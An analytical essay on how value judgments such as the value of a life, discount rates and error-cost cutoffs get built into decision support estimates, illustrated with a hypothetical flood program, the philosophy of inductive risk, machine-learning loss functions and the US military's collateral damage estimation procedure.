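# Value judgments built into the numbers of decision support systems

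## How a value judgment gets into an estimate

A decision support system is a procedure or program that gives estimates or recommendations to decision-makers. Most are software, though some are worksheets or manuals that officials work through. Hospitals, courts, armies and finance ministries use them, and they usually produce a number, such as the civilian deaths to expect from a strike, the cost of a drug per year of healthy life, the net benefit of a regulation, or the chance that someone on probation will offend again. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that these systems do not make decisions themselves but often strongly influence the people who do.

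An estimate from a decision support system looks like a measurement, and in part it is one, but it also depends on value parameters. These are inputs or settings whose right size depends at least partly on what matters and how much, not only on facts. An obvious example is the amount of money that a system assigns to saving one life. Others are harder to spot, and someone who reads only the final figure may not know they exist.

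### From data to the screen

A river town might use a program to choose its flood defences. The program starts with data on river levels, rainfall, building costs and the locations of houses. A model then estimates how deep the water in the streets would be after a given amount of rain, and how many people would die at that depth. *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (Winsberg and Harvard 2024) distinguishes a model's variables, which change over time and place, from its parameters, which are fixed quantities that govern how the variables relate. It calls the variables whose final values the user wants to know "end points". In the flood model, the depth of water is a variable, the share of people who die at a given depth is a parameter, and the number of deaths is an end point. Finally, a rule turns end points into advice. It might convert the deaths each plan prevents into money, subtract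 the plan's cost, and recommend the plan with the largest remainder.

People make choices at each of these steps. Holland Michel argues that data mean nothing until someone adds an assumption. Software can count the calls between two phones, but an analyst has to assume that many calls indicate that the callers belong to the same organisation. Planning software needs a different kind of assumption, because it can only optimise once someone has put numbers on qualities such as the military significance of a target. Whether two callers belong to the same group is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, but how much a target matters depends partly on what the campaign is for.

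### Five kinds of value parameter

Most of the value judgments in these systems take one of five forms.

- A scope rule fixes which people, harms or benefits the estimate counts at all. Example: the flood program counts registered residents and leaves out visitors at a campsite.
- A weight fixes how much of one good is worth a unit of another. Example: the program treats one prevented death as worth £4 million.
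- A discount rate is the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits shrink when an analyst compares them with present ones. Example: at 3 per cent, £100 of benefit thirty years away counts as about £41 today.
- An error-cost ratio states how many times worse one kind of mistake is than the opposite kind. Example: the town holds that missing a flood is nine times as bad as evacuating for nothing.
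- A cutoff is the level of an estimate at which the permitted or recommended action changes. Example: the town evacuates once the chance of a flood passes 10 per cent.

The 10 per cent in the last example follows from the nine in the one before it. Let a needless evacuation cost one unit, let a missed flood cost *k* units, and let *p* be the chance of a flood. Counting only these two mistakes, staying put has an expected cost of *pk* and evacuating has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Evacuation is the better bet when *pk* is larger than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is larger than 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 9 the cutoff is 10 per cent; with *k* at 1 it is 50 per cent. So an engineer who sets the alarm at 50 per cent, perhaps because it seems a natural midpoint, has treated a missed flood as no worse than a wasted night in a school gym. (Some cutoffs do a different job, such as fixing when a more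 senior person must approve.)

Scope rules are probably the easiest of the five to overlook, because what they exclude doesn't appear in the result. Winsberg and Harvard discuss an example from April 2020, when the biologist Carl Bergstrom used a simple epidemic model to argue on Twitter for a 30-day lockdown in India. He wrote that the lockdown would cut the share of people infected from 90 to 70 per cent and save more than five million lives. They criticise the factual inputs, including an assumed fatality rate of 2 per cent. They also object that the model left out food insecurity, schooling and deaths from other causes, so even with perfect predictions of infections it would have been inadequate for anyone who wanted to weigh those harms too.

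### Settings that are part fact and part value

Many settings involve both a fact for experts to find and a value judgment for politicians to make.

In September 2026 the UK Treasury announced a cut in the discount rate in its Green Book, the government's manual for appraising public spending. As Preetika Parashuraman reported for Reuters, the rate was to fall from 3.5 to 3 per cent. That raises the present worth of £100 in thirty years from about £36 to about £41, although no railway or hospital has become any more useful. HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* devotes a chapter to choosing the parameters of the Ramsey rule, a formula from which economists build such a rate:

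*r* = δ + μ*g*

In the formula *r* = δ + μ*g*, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the forecast growth of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, δ, is how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later, which no forecast can settle. The elasticity of marginal utility, μ, is how quickly an extra pound loses its worth as people grow richer. Economists can look for evidence of μ in how people behave, but choosing μ also involves a judgment about how much a gain to the better-off should count. If δ is 1.5 per cent, μ is 1 and *g* is 2 per cent, the discount rate is 3.5 per cent. If μ is 1.5 instead, the rate is 4.5 per cent. Someone who sees only the final rate cannot tell whether it changed because of a gloomier growth forecast or a different view of what the present owes the future.

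The money value of a prevented death also combines an empirical estimate with a value judgment. A 2020 scoping study for the UK government found that the Green Book's figure rested on a very small survey of the public from the 1990s. According to the study, a larger and newer survey would describe current preferences better. Such a survey could not show that public preferences about small changes in risk are the right basis for deciding whom the state protects.

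Even an input that looks factual can reflect a value judgment. Suppose the town has two rainfall records, one likely to overstate the danger and one likely to understate it. Winsberg and Harvard's analysis implies that a modeller has a reason to use the record whose likely error they think is less serious. Philosophers disagree about whether a careful analyst could avoid such choices.

### A worked example

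Suppose the town can build plan A, plan B or neither. Plan A costs £40 million and prevents ten deaths, while plan B costs £10 million and prevents four. The program multiplies the deaths prevented by a weight, *v*, in millions of pounds per death, and subtracts the cost. Plan A's net benefit is therefore 10*v* − 40, and plan B's is 4*v* − 10. The program recommends the plan with the larger net benefit, or neither if both are negative.

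| Value per death prevented | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | −£20 million | −£2 million | Neither |
| £4 million | £0 | £6 million | B |
| £6 million | £20 million | £14 million | A |

The engineering is the same in all three rows. Only the weight differs, and it is enough to produce every possible recommendation.

A break-even value is the size of a value parameter at which the recommendation changes, and this example has two. Plan B becomes better than doing nothing when 4*v* passes 10, at £2.5 million per death prevented. Plan A becomes better than plan B when 10*v* − 40 passes 4*v* − 10, at £5 million per death prevented, because moving from B to A costs another £30 million and prevents another six deaths. At £4.5 million per death prevented, plan B is still the best option, but someone looking only at plan A's average cost of £4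 million per death prevented could wrongly choose A. That average shows only that A is better than doing nothing.

The screen shows only the name of the recommended plan, so a reader cannot tell whether the weight was close to a break-even value. Two councillors who value a prevented death at £6 million and £9 million disagree widely but both get plan A, while a difference as small as that between £4.9 million and £5.1 million changes which flood defences the program recommends. Analysts have techniques for displaying break-even values, but this program uses none of them.

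Other settings can change the recommendation even when the weight stays the same. At £6 million, the program recommends plan A. Suppose that two of the ten people A would save are visitors at the campsite. A scope rule that counts only residents lowers A's total to eight deaths prevented and its net benefit to £8 million. Plan B would save four people, all residents, so its net benefit stays at £14 million and the program now recommends B. The printout would show "8" for plan A, just as it would if a hydrologist had concluded that the two campers would survive anyway, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether the figure reflects a finding about water or a decision about who counts.

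If the campers are counted but all the deaths would come in a flood twenty years from now, a discount rate of 3 per cent reduces plan A's benefit from £60 million to about £33 million and plan B's from £24 million to about £13 million. Plan A then loses about £7 million and plan B gains about £3 million, so the recommendation is B again.

### Documented, unseen and unintended judgments

The £4 million or £6 million in the flood program could have got there in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

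A documented judgment is one that somebody made deliberately and wrote down where the decision-maker will read it. For example, the first page of the council's briefing might include the £4 million value that the program assigns to a prevented death and the name of whoever chose that figure, so councillors can object to it.

Often a value judgment is recorded, but users never see the record. The figure may be in a technical annex or a settings file that a programmer could easily find but a councillor would not know to check. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026), a philosophical analysis of a cybersecurity risk framework called CIIM, describes such ethical decisions as "frozen" into a model's design. The designers of CIIM included the cost of intervening in its reward function, the score that the system learns to maximise. As a result, it will not recommend the strongest response to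 a threat when that response costs too much. This may well be sensible, but a security officer who sees a moderate recommendation could take it for an assessment of the threat, when it is partly a judgment about how much safety is worth. The paper recommends stating such choices openly and letting the professionals who use the tool review them.

Some value judgments get into an estimate without anyone making them deliberately. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, give the example of delivery routes. A planner who works by hand tries to keep the route short but cannot check every possibility, so the route keeps some slack and drivers can adapt their work a little. Software that minimises travel time removes the slack, and the drivers may suffer for it. The client may have asked for that pace of work, or it may only be a result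 of the objective function, the quantity that the software minimises. Bellenguez and colleagues add that the calculation rarely includes where a driver would like to stop for lunch.

The flood program could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its programmer reuses code that ranks projects by benefit divided by cost. Plan A scores 0.25*v* and plan B scores 0.4*v*, so B ranks first whatever value the council puts on a life. Ranking by ratio makes sense for an official spreading a fixed budget over many towns, but when a single town is choosing between these two plans, it rules out the larger one, even if no one intended that.

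*Choice processes in modelling for policy support* lists four moments at which bias can enter a modeller's work: noticing that an issue calls for a choice, listing the options, choosing, and evaluating the choice afterwards. The programmer with the borrowed code went wrong at the first, by not noticing that there was a choice to make. Bias can enter systems that learn from data by another route, because training produces their settings and no person writes them. Holland Michel cites an Amazon program for vetting job applicants that marked down résumés containing words related to women. It had learned from records in which the company hired men more often than women.

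Better record-keeping helps most with judgments that people know they are making. Winsberg and Harvard think that modellers can rarely spell out all the considerations behind a complex model, because the choices are too numerous and entangled. That seems right for an epidemic model with hundreds of inputs, but it is a poor reason to leave a single figure in pounds per death out of the record.

### What an overseer can miss

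An overseer is anyone entitled to check or overrule the use of a system: a commander, minister, legislator, court or auditor, or the public. Suppose the flood program's weight is set at £4 million, the program recommends plan B, and the council sends in an auditor. She checks the river gauges, the map, the builders' quotes and the arithmetic, and finds them all in order. The council approves plan B, and so declines to spend £30 million to prevent six deaths. The councillors might have voted the other way if someone had put that choice to them directly. The auditor's check could not have caught this, because the data and the arithmetic contained no errors.

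A council has reasons to leave the weight unchanged. With a single national figure, a death in one town counts the same as a death in the next, and officials can't pick whichever number favours the plan they already want. But councillors can only accept a figure for those reasons if they know the estimate includes it.

The problem grows as systems take over more steps. Holland Michel describes military software that could detect a target, estimate its role, simulate several ways of attacking it and select one. A person would then approve or reject that single plan, and approving it would mean accepting every weight and cutoff used to produce it. Showing an official only one plan leaves little room for the judgement that official guidance can call for. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the new edition makes clear that value for money is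 a balanced judgement that no single headline metric determines, and it asks decision makers to consider risk, uncertainty and effects without a price.

Bellenguez and colleagues observe that when analysts and decision-makers divide responsibility, some questions go unaddressed because each side believes the other is dealing with them. The engineer who typed in £4 million may have thought the figure was council policy, while the council thought it was an engineering matter.

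## Can an analyst keep value judgments out of an estimate?

The engineer who entered £4 million into the flood program could have left the box blank and asked the council to fill it in. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether analysts could do this with every value judgment, so that their estimates contained only facts. Analysts can leave many of these judgments to others, including the threshold for acting, which is often the most important choice. They can't do this with choices they made without noticing while producing the estimate, or choices whose alternatives they had no time to try.

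### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that scientists cannot avoid value judgments.

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

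If all three are true, making value judgments is part of a scientist's job. Rudner compared two claims that a factory might test on a sample, one that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and the other that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

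Other philosophers had argued for the same conclusion by pointing out that scientists choose their topics and have biases. Rudner thought this argument too weak, since an opponent could reply that scientists choose a topic before the science starts and that bias is a failing to correct. His own argument concerns the step from evidence to conclusion, which no scientist can skip.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the danger in that step "inductive risk", meaning the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Heather Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that Hempel denied that values can count as evidence. Wanting a drug to be safe is no reason to think that it is. Values only help to decide how much evidence to ask for.

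### How the costs of error fix a cutoff

The rule behind the flood alarm described earlier gives Rudner's third premise an exact form. Let *p* be the chance of a flood, C₁ the cost of acting needlessly and C₂ the cost of failing to act. Counting only mistakes, evacuating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C₁ and staying has one of *p*C₂, so evacuation is the better choice when

*p* > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

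The *k* of the earlier version is C₂ divided by C₁, so only the ratio of the two costs matters.

Suppose the forecast gives an 8 per cent chance of a flood. If a missed flood is 20 times as bad as a needless evacuation, the cutoff is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and the town should evacuate. If a missed flood is only 5 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/6, or 16.7 per cent, and it should not. The advice changes at a ratio of 11.5, which is 92 divided by 8. Two councillors who accept the same forecast could therefore disagree about evacuating because they judge the harm of each error differently.

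It may seem odd that the rule leaves out the cost of an evacuation that turns out to be necessary. In fact C₂ already allows for it. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, pointed out that a choice between two acts depends only on how much better or worse one is than the other in each possible situation. If evacuating costs 1 unit whether or not the river rises, and a flood in a full town costs 21, then C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 20, because the town that stays at least saves the price of the evacuation. (This assumes that evacuating prevents the whole loss.)

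### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report how probable each one is. Whoever has to act can then combine that probability with their own view of how bad the possible outcomes would be.

His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor might want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet might want to give it to pet monkeys. The same evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which use to plan for. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer to anyone with less at stake.

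The river town has the same problem. At the campsite, where leaving is easy, a missed flood might be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cutoff for evacuating at about 2 per cent. At a nursing home, moving frail residents is itself dangerous, so the ratio might be 5 and the cutoff 16.7 per cent. If the chance of a flood is 8 per cent, the campers should leave and the residents should stay. A program that displays "8 per cent" lets each site apply its own cutoff, whereas one that displays only "flood expected" gives both the same advice, which is wrong for the nursing home. Jeffrey's reply seems right to me as advice on what a decision support system should display when users can work out their own cutoffs.

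Rudner had anticipated the objection that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 8 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 8 per cent, and so must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either.

I think Jeffrey has the stronger argument here. Suppose a hydrologist trusts two models equally, and one gives a 4 per cent chance of a flood while the other gives 12. She can report the average, 8 per cent, without accepting either model's figure. That average is enough to apply the cutoff rule, because expected loss rises linearly with the probability. She can calculate it without considering how much harm an error could do to the town, though that harm does matter when she decides whether to spend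 another week building a third model.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and he conceded that Rudner's objection was a serious one on this point. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, because electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

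### Believing something without acting on it

Isaac Levi's 1960 essay, reprinted as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), defends the view that scientists can and should accept hypotheses without consulting their own preferences. Robert Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, sets out Levi's central point that someone can accept a hypothesis without having any practical objective, so accepting it is different from choosing to act on it. Scientists do need a minimum standard of evidence, but it can come from the shared rules of their discipline. Once they have committed to those rules, they don't need to make further value judgments.

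Audi, who largely sides with Levi, uses Rudner's drug example to distinguish whether a hypothesis meets the scientific standard from whether it is reasonable to act on it. A scientist could accept that the drug is not toxic, plan more tests, and still oppose putting it into general use. The same scientist might take the drug in a life-or-death emergency.

That distinction is sound, but it protects a decision support system less than a journal article, because people consult the system to act. If a laboratory reports "no significant effect" under its field's usual 5 per cent standard, the chemist who ran the test may have made no moral judgment. But an official who reads the result as "safe" has adopted a balance between false alarms and missed dangers that nobody chose for that purpose. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that conceded there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance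 levels.

Levi's view also depends on how much the rules determine. According to Audi, Levi left open in 1960 whether they would lead all investigators to set the same minimum probabilities. If they don't, something else must help determine which minimums each investigator sets.

### Choices made before any probability exists

Douglas applied the argument to earlier stages of research. Scientists take inductive risks when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, so any probability they then calculate depends on those choices. Her main example is research into whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

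The first choice is the level of statistical significance, which sets how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals must be to count as real. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more true effects. For a given experiment, researchers cannot reduce both errors. Using more animals would allow them to, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of only 200 rats. False alarms tend to bring needless regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects leave the public exposed.

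Classifying the data proved just as difficult. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats they had dosed with dioxin for two years. Pathologists counted the tumours on the same slides of female rats' livers three times and got a different number each time. The first count was for the original study, the second was for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and the third was at the request of the paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists who did the third count could not agree and settled doubtful slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

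Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists could not fully solve this problem, because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver in other ways. Most of the borderline growths were on slides from rats given those doses. Pathologists who called every doubtful growth harmless, or every one malignant, could therefore foresee whether their practice would lead to stricter or looser regulations.

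Finally, someone had to interpret the counts. The rats on the lowest dose did not have a significantly higher rate of tumours than the undosed rats. That might mean that there is a safe dose, or that the study was too small to detect an effect. With 50 female rats at each dose, a dose that gave cancer to an extra 1 per cent of rats would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of causing no extra cancers in the group. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

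A defender of Jeffrey can answer that the analyst should carry these doubts forward. The pathologists could record borderline growths as borderline, and the statisticians could calculate the risk under each reading. I think this works for the dioxin study as Douglas describes it. Three readings of the slides and two assumptions about a safe dose give six results, which a regulator could easily compare. But each further choice between two options doubles the number, and twenty such choices give more than a million combinations, so somebody has to decide which ones to run.

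### Hedged reports

The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended value-free science by arguing that analysts can always make a weaker claim. An analyst who cannot justify a single probability can report a range, state that an outcome is possible, or make the conclusion conditional on an assumption. Betz argues that analysts can weaken claims in this way until they are as secure as the facts policymakers take for granted, for example, that coal burns. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Under its guidance, the form of a finding depends on how much scientists know.

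Suppose the hydrologist reports a 3 to 15 per cent chance of a flood. If the council thinks a missed flood is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, its cutoff for evacuating is 16.7 per cent. That is above the whole range, so the council can decide not to evacuate without a more exact figure. If the ratio is 20, the cutoff of 4.8 per cent falls inside the range, and the council has to decide how cautious to be. It could use the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey called this a counsel of extreme pessimism, and here it would mean evacuating the town even if the chance of a flood were one in a million. Still, the hydrologist has left the council to decide how cautious to be, as Betz would want.

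But she also had to choose the width of the range. A range of 0 to 100 per cent is certain to be right but useless to the council, while a narrower one is more useful and more likely to be wrong. Deciding when a range is safe enough to publish looks very much like the decision in Rudner's second premise. Conditional statements are better at keeping value judgments out. She can advise the council, "If a missed flood is more than 11.5 times as bad as a needless evacuation, evacuate", without saying how bad either mistake is, although this advice takes the 8 per cent as given.

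*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a critique of Betz, argues that the panel still has to "translate" claims and that the criticism from inductive risk still applies to its work. Katie Steele makes a related case about scientific advice in general in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty, but thinks advisers have to make value judgments because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

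The difficulty is clearest when an adviser has to convert a belief into a fixed scale. Suppose the river authority issues a green warning below 5 per cent and an amber one from 5 to 20. A hydrologist who thinks the chance is "around 5 per cent, perhaps a bit less" can't express that with either colour. If she picks amber because a wrong green would be worse, she has decided for the town which error matters more. Printing her own words next to the colour would help a human reader, but not a program that sends out the buses based on the colour.

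### Values in the history of a large model

A model may also contain choices that its current users didn't make and could not list. Eric Winsberg and Justin Biddle have argued this about climate models. Teams build these models over decades by adding new parts to old code, so early priorities affect what later versions do well. A team that works first on getting average temperature right, for example, may end up with a model that is less reliable about local rainfall. Scientists estimate a forecast's uncertainty partly by comparing such models, so the early priorities affect the stated uncertainty too. Reporting a probability instead of a conclusion doesn't remove that influence.

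Choosing what to model first is more than a choice of topic, because users often rely on a model for quantities its builders didn't prioritize. A probability for rainfall looks the same on the screen as one for temperature, even if the builders put temperature first. Someone in Rudner's day might have called this only a choice of topic, which would be fair if users relied on a model solely for the quantities its builders had cared about.

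I think this matters more when nobody can check the forecasts. If a service has issued thousands of forecasts of an 8 per cent chance of rain, and rain followed about 8 per cent of them, users have good reason to trust the number whatever priorities went into the code. There is no comparable record for the climate of 2100, or for a flood that comes once in 200 years. *Inductive risk* (2022) concludes that the argument does not completely refute the ideal of value-free science but remains a powerful criticism of it. For decision support systems, the argument is strongest where forecasts have no track record and nobody can rerun the model with different choices.

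### Machine learning

A program that learns from data can produce a probability without accepting anything, so it may resemble the analyst Jeffrey had in mind. Winnie Ma and Vincent Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, question how neutral that probability is. They treat a prediction such as "There's a 75% chance that Patient A has medical condition m" as a belief, or something like one, because the system is disposed to reason and act on it. They ask whether moral and practical stakes bear on what a system ought to believe. One of them finds it plausible that a prejudiced risk score wrongs the person it describes even if nobody sees or uses it. The other does not, and their disagreement turns on Levi's distinction between belief and action.

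Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) that machine learning systems require "ineliminable contextual value judgments". She imagines Nora, a competent job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. Most tools for explaining such decisions would point to features of Nora's CV. Kasirzadeh argues that a full explanation also has to cover the system's design, including its loss function, the measure of error that the system is trained to minimize.

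A loss function can put a value judgment inside the probability itself. Suppose a developer trains the flood program to give a forecast, *q*, and penalises it by the squared gap between *q* and what happened, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. When the true chance is *p*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so with enough data the program should learn to report the true chance. Now suppose the developer worries about missed floods and multiplies the penalty by *k* whenever a flood occurred. The smallest average penalty then comes at

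*q* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With a true flood chance of 8 per cent and *k* at 20, the screen shows 63 per cent. A council that evacuates when the display passes 50 per cent will act as it would with the true probability and a cutoff of 4.8 per cent. But if the council mistakes the 63 per cent for a probability and applies its own 4.8 per cent cutoff to it, it counts the harm of a missed flood twice, and would evacuate the town at a true chance of about a quarter of 1 per cent. Here the analyst could have kept the value judgment out of the estimate by leaving the penalties equal and letting the council set the cutoff.

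The same question comes up when people choose between programs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, 2025, revised August 2026) examines what a benchmark score can support. A benchmark tests programs on a fixed set of cases and ranks them by a chosen measure of error. If the test cases are numerous, independent of the program's training, and drawn at random from one population, the score is a good estimate of how the program will do on new cases from that population. Any broader claim needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state those assumptions, support them with evidence, and narrow the claim where the evidence is weak. For the flood program, one such assumption would be that the river still behaves as it did when the test data were collected. As Rudner would have expected, how much evidence a town should demand for that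 assumption depends on what happens if it is false.

The measure of error needs the same scrutiny. Imagine two programs tested on 1,000 nights, 50 of them with floods.

| | Missed floods | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a missed flood is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 10 | 40 | 95% | 240 |
| Program Y | 30 | 10 | 96% | 610 |

Program X misses 10 floods and raises 40 false alarms, while program Y misses 30 floods and raises 10 false alarms. Program Y is more accurate because accuracy counts every error equally. If a missed flood is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the two programs are equally good, since 10 × 1.5 + 40 and 30 × 1.5 + 10 both equal 55. A town that thinks a missed flood is worse than that should buy program X, despite its lower accuracy.

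## How the US military estimates civilian casualties before a strike

US forces use a real procedure with the same kinds of settings as the imaginary flood program. Before many air strikes and artillery attacks, a trained analyst assesses the danger to civilians and, if necessary, estimates how many the attack would injure or kill. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and a commander needs some idea of the harm to compare the two. The estimate also helps determine who may approve the attack.

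The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the body of the most senior US officers, set out the rules in an instruction titled *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and revised it under the same title in 2015. Both versions are now public, but at least one later version, 3160.01C, is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. The basic procedure seems to have survived, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still list the instruction and a casualty estimation worksheet among their training course materials.

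### Five levels of assessment

An analyst works through a series of checks, from crude to detailed, and rates the result of each "low" or "high". After a "low", forces may attack under the restrictions for that level of check. The analyst moves to the next level only after a "high".

1. Level 1 starts by confirming that the target is what the planners think it is. The analyst then draws a line around it, far enough out to cover the effects of almost any conventional US weapon, and looks for civilians, civilian buildings and hazards such as chemical plants inside the line.
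2. Level 2 repeats the search with a distance that applies to guided weapons.
3. Level 3 uses the distance for one particular warhead and fuze setting.
4. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors. It generally requires the weapon to explode underground or inside the target building, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments.
5. Level 5 estimates the number of civilian casualties.

An attack rated "low" at one of the first four levels therefore usually goes ahead without a casualty figure. Some targets go to level 5 regardless of the earlier results, including buildings with both military and civilian uses and sites that could release a toxic cloud if bombed.

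Up to level 4, "low" means that the analyst found no civilian object within the danger distance. At level 5, it means instead that the estimated number of casualties is no higher than the casualty cutoff, above which a strike needs higher approval. With a cutoff of 15, an attack that the analyst expects to injure or kill 12 civilians is "low". An overseer who hears only that word could easily think that no civilians are nearby.

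Each level protects civilians by restricting the attack, but the restrictions can put the mission or US forces at risk. A buried bomb may fail to destroy the target, and a fixed direction of approach may take a pilot over enemy defences. The Joint Chiefs describe the procedure as a way to balance risks to the mission, to US forces and to civilians. In practice the analyst looks for a less harmful weapon or method that will "still accomplish the mission", which treats the military effect as fixed. The worksheet does not cover whether a somewhat less certain result would be worth ten fewer casualties, which is a question for the commander.

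Urgency can also outweigh the estimate. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody should use the methodology as the sole reason to delay an attack on a time-sensitive target. In 2015 they extended this to any "legal military target". They also described a quicker "field" estimate, which aircrew or forward observers typically give verbally when time is short, and called it a degraded mode that can increase risk.

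### The hazard radius

The analyst measures a hazard radius (officially the collateral effects radius) out from the target, and the ground within it is the hazard area. At levels 1 to 3, the radius extends to the point where the chance of serious or lethal injury falls below 10 per cent for an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground in summer-weight clothing.

Weapons tests can help to answer the factual question of how fast the danger falls with distance. Choosing 10 per cent rather than 1 or 20 is a value judgment about how much risk bystanders should bear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff came close to saying so in 2015, when they ruled out using the methodology for live-fire training because its assumptions allow "a greater level of risk than acceptable for training".

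The limit also treats a risk that falls gradually with distance as if it ended at a line. Suppose 50 people are at a street market just beyond the line, and each has a 4 per cent chance of serious injury. On average two would be seriously injured, but the analyst counts none. If the market were a few steps closer, inside the line, the analyst would go to level 5 and count all 50, because the worksheet treats everyone outdoors in the hazard area as a casualty. The same limit can therefore make the estimate too low or far too high, depending on where people are.

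The radius includes an allowance for inaccuracy. Its compilers start with two errors, the distance within which 90 per cent of munitions land around the aimpoint and the distance within which the target's true position lies 90 per cent of the time. They combine them as

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Hypothetical errors of 6 and 8 metres give a combined error of 10 metres. The sizes of the errors are facts, but planning for 90 per cent of cases is a choice about how often a bad miss is tolerable. Planning for 95 or 99 per cent would give a longer radius and protect more people. The compilers also round each radius up, which makes the assessment slightly more cautious.

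The tables are also based on rolling terrain and soft soil. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2015 that the true radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground than the published one. An analyst who uses the published radius there will tend to miss people who are in danger.

At level 4 the limit changes from injury to damage, on the theory that blast mainly hurts people indoors by bringing the building down on them. The 2009 version words this limit inconsistently. In one place it is less than 1 per cent structural damage to neighbouring buildings, and in another it is less than a 1 per cent *probability* of such damage. A wall that is certain to crack slightly could meet the first standard and fail the second.

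The level 4 radius also depends on how well the neighbouring buildings resist blast. The Joint Chiefs let the analyst base it on the nearest building, base it on the weakest one, or work out a separate radius for each. Suppose a concrete block stands nearest to the target and a mud-brick house a little further away. The radius for concrete may be short enough to leave both buildings out, while the longer radius for mud brick may take in both, so that the residents of the concrete block are counted too. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that choosing the weaker building can produce a higher casualty estimate.

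Separate radii give the most refined answer but take longer. An analyst who takes a shortcut has to decide which error is worse and, like the pathologists who reread the dioxin slides, can foresee which choice will give the higher number. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to be consistent, to record their assumptions in the target's file and to mention them when briefing the commander. If the briefing does include them, this is one of the better documented judgments in the procedure.

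### The casualty formula

At level 5 the analyst fills in one line of a worksheet for each building or outdoor area that the attack would affect:

casualties = (floor area in sq ft / 1,000) × share affected × people per 1,000 sq ft × casualty factor

The share affected is the percentage of the building inside the hazard area, rounded to the nearest 5 per cent. The number of people comes from a table for the region. The table has rows for building types such as flats, schools, shops and hospitals, with separate figures for day, night and special events. Better intelligence about a particular building can replace the table's figure.

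The casualty factor is the share of those people the analyst expects to become casualties, and is either 0.25 or 1.0. People indoors get 1.0 if any part of their building lies within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. People in the open always get 1.0.

Take a four-storey block of flats with floors of 80 by 50 feet, which makes 16,000 square feet in all. Half of it lies in the hazard area. Suppose the table gives 5 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 by day. (All these figures are invented.) If the block reaches only the outer half of the radius, the night estimate is

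16 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.25 = 10

If one corner of the block reaches the inner half, the factor becomes 1.0 and the estimate is 40.

| | Outer half only (factor 0.25) | Any part in the inner half (factor 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Night, 5 people per 1,000 sq ft | 10 | 40 |
| Day, 2 people per 1,000 sq ft | 4 | 16 |

Moving the aimpoint by a metre could divide the casualty estimate by four, though it would hardly change what happens to most of the residents. Yet students in training have to get within 10 per cent of the approved answer. They can agree that closely because they all apply the same rule, but their agreement doesn't show that the rule is accurate.

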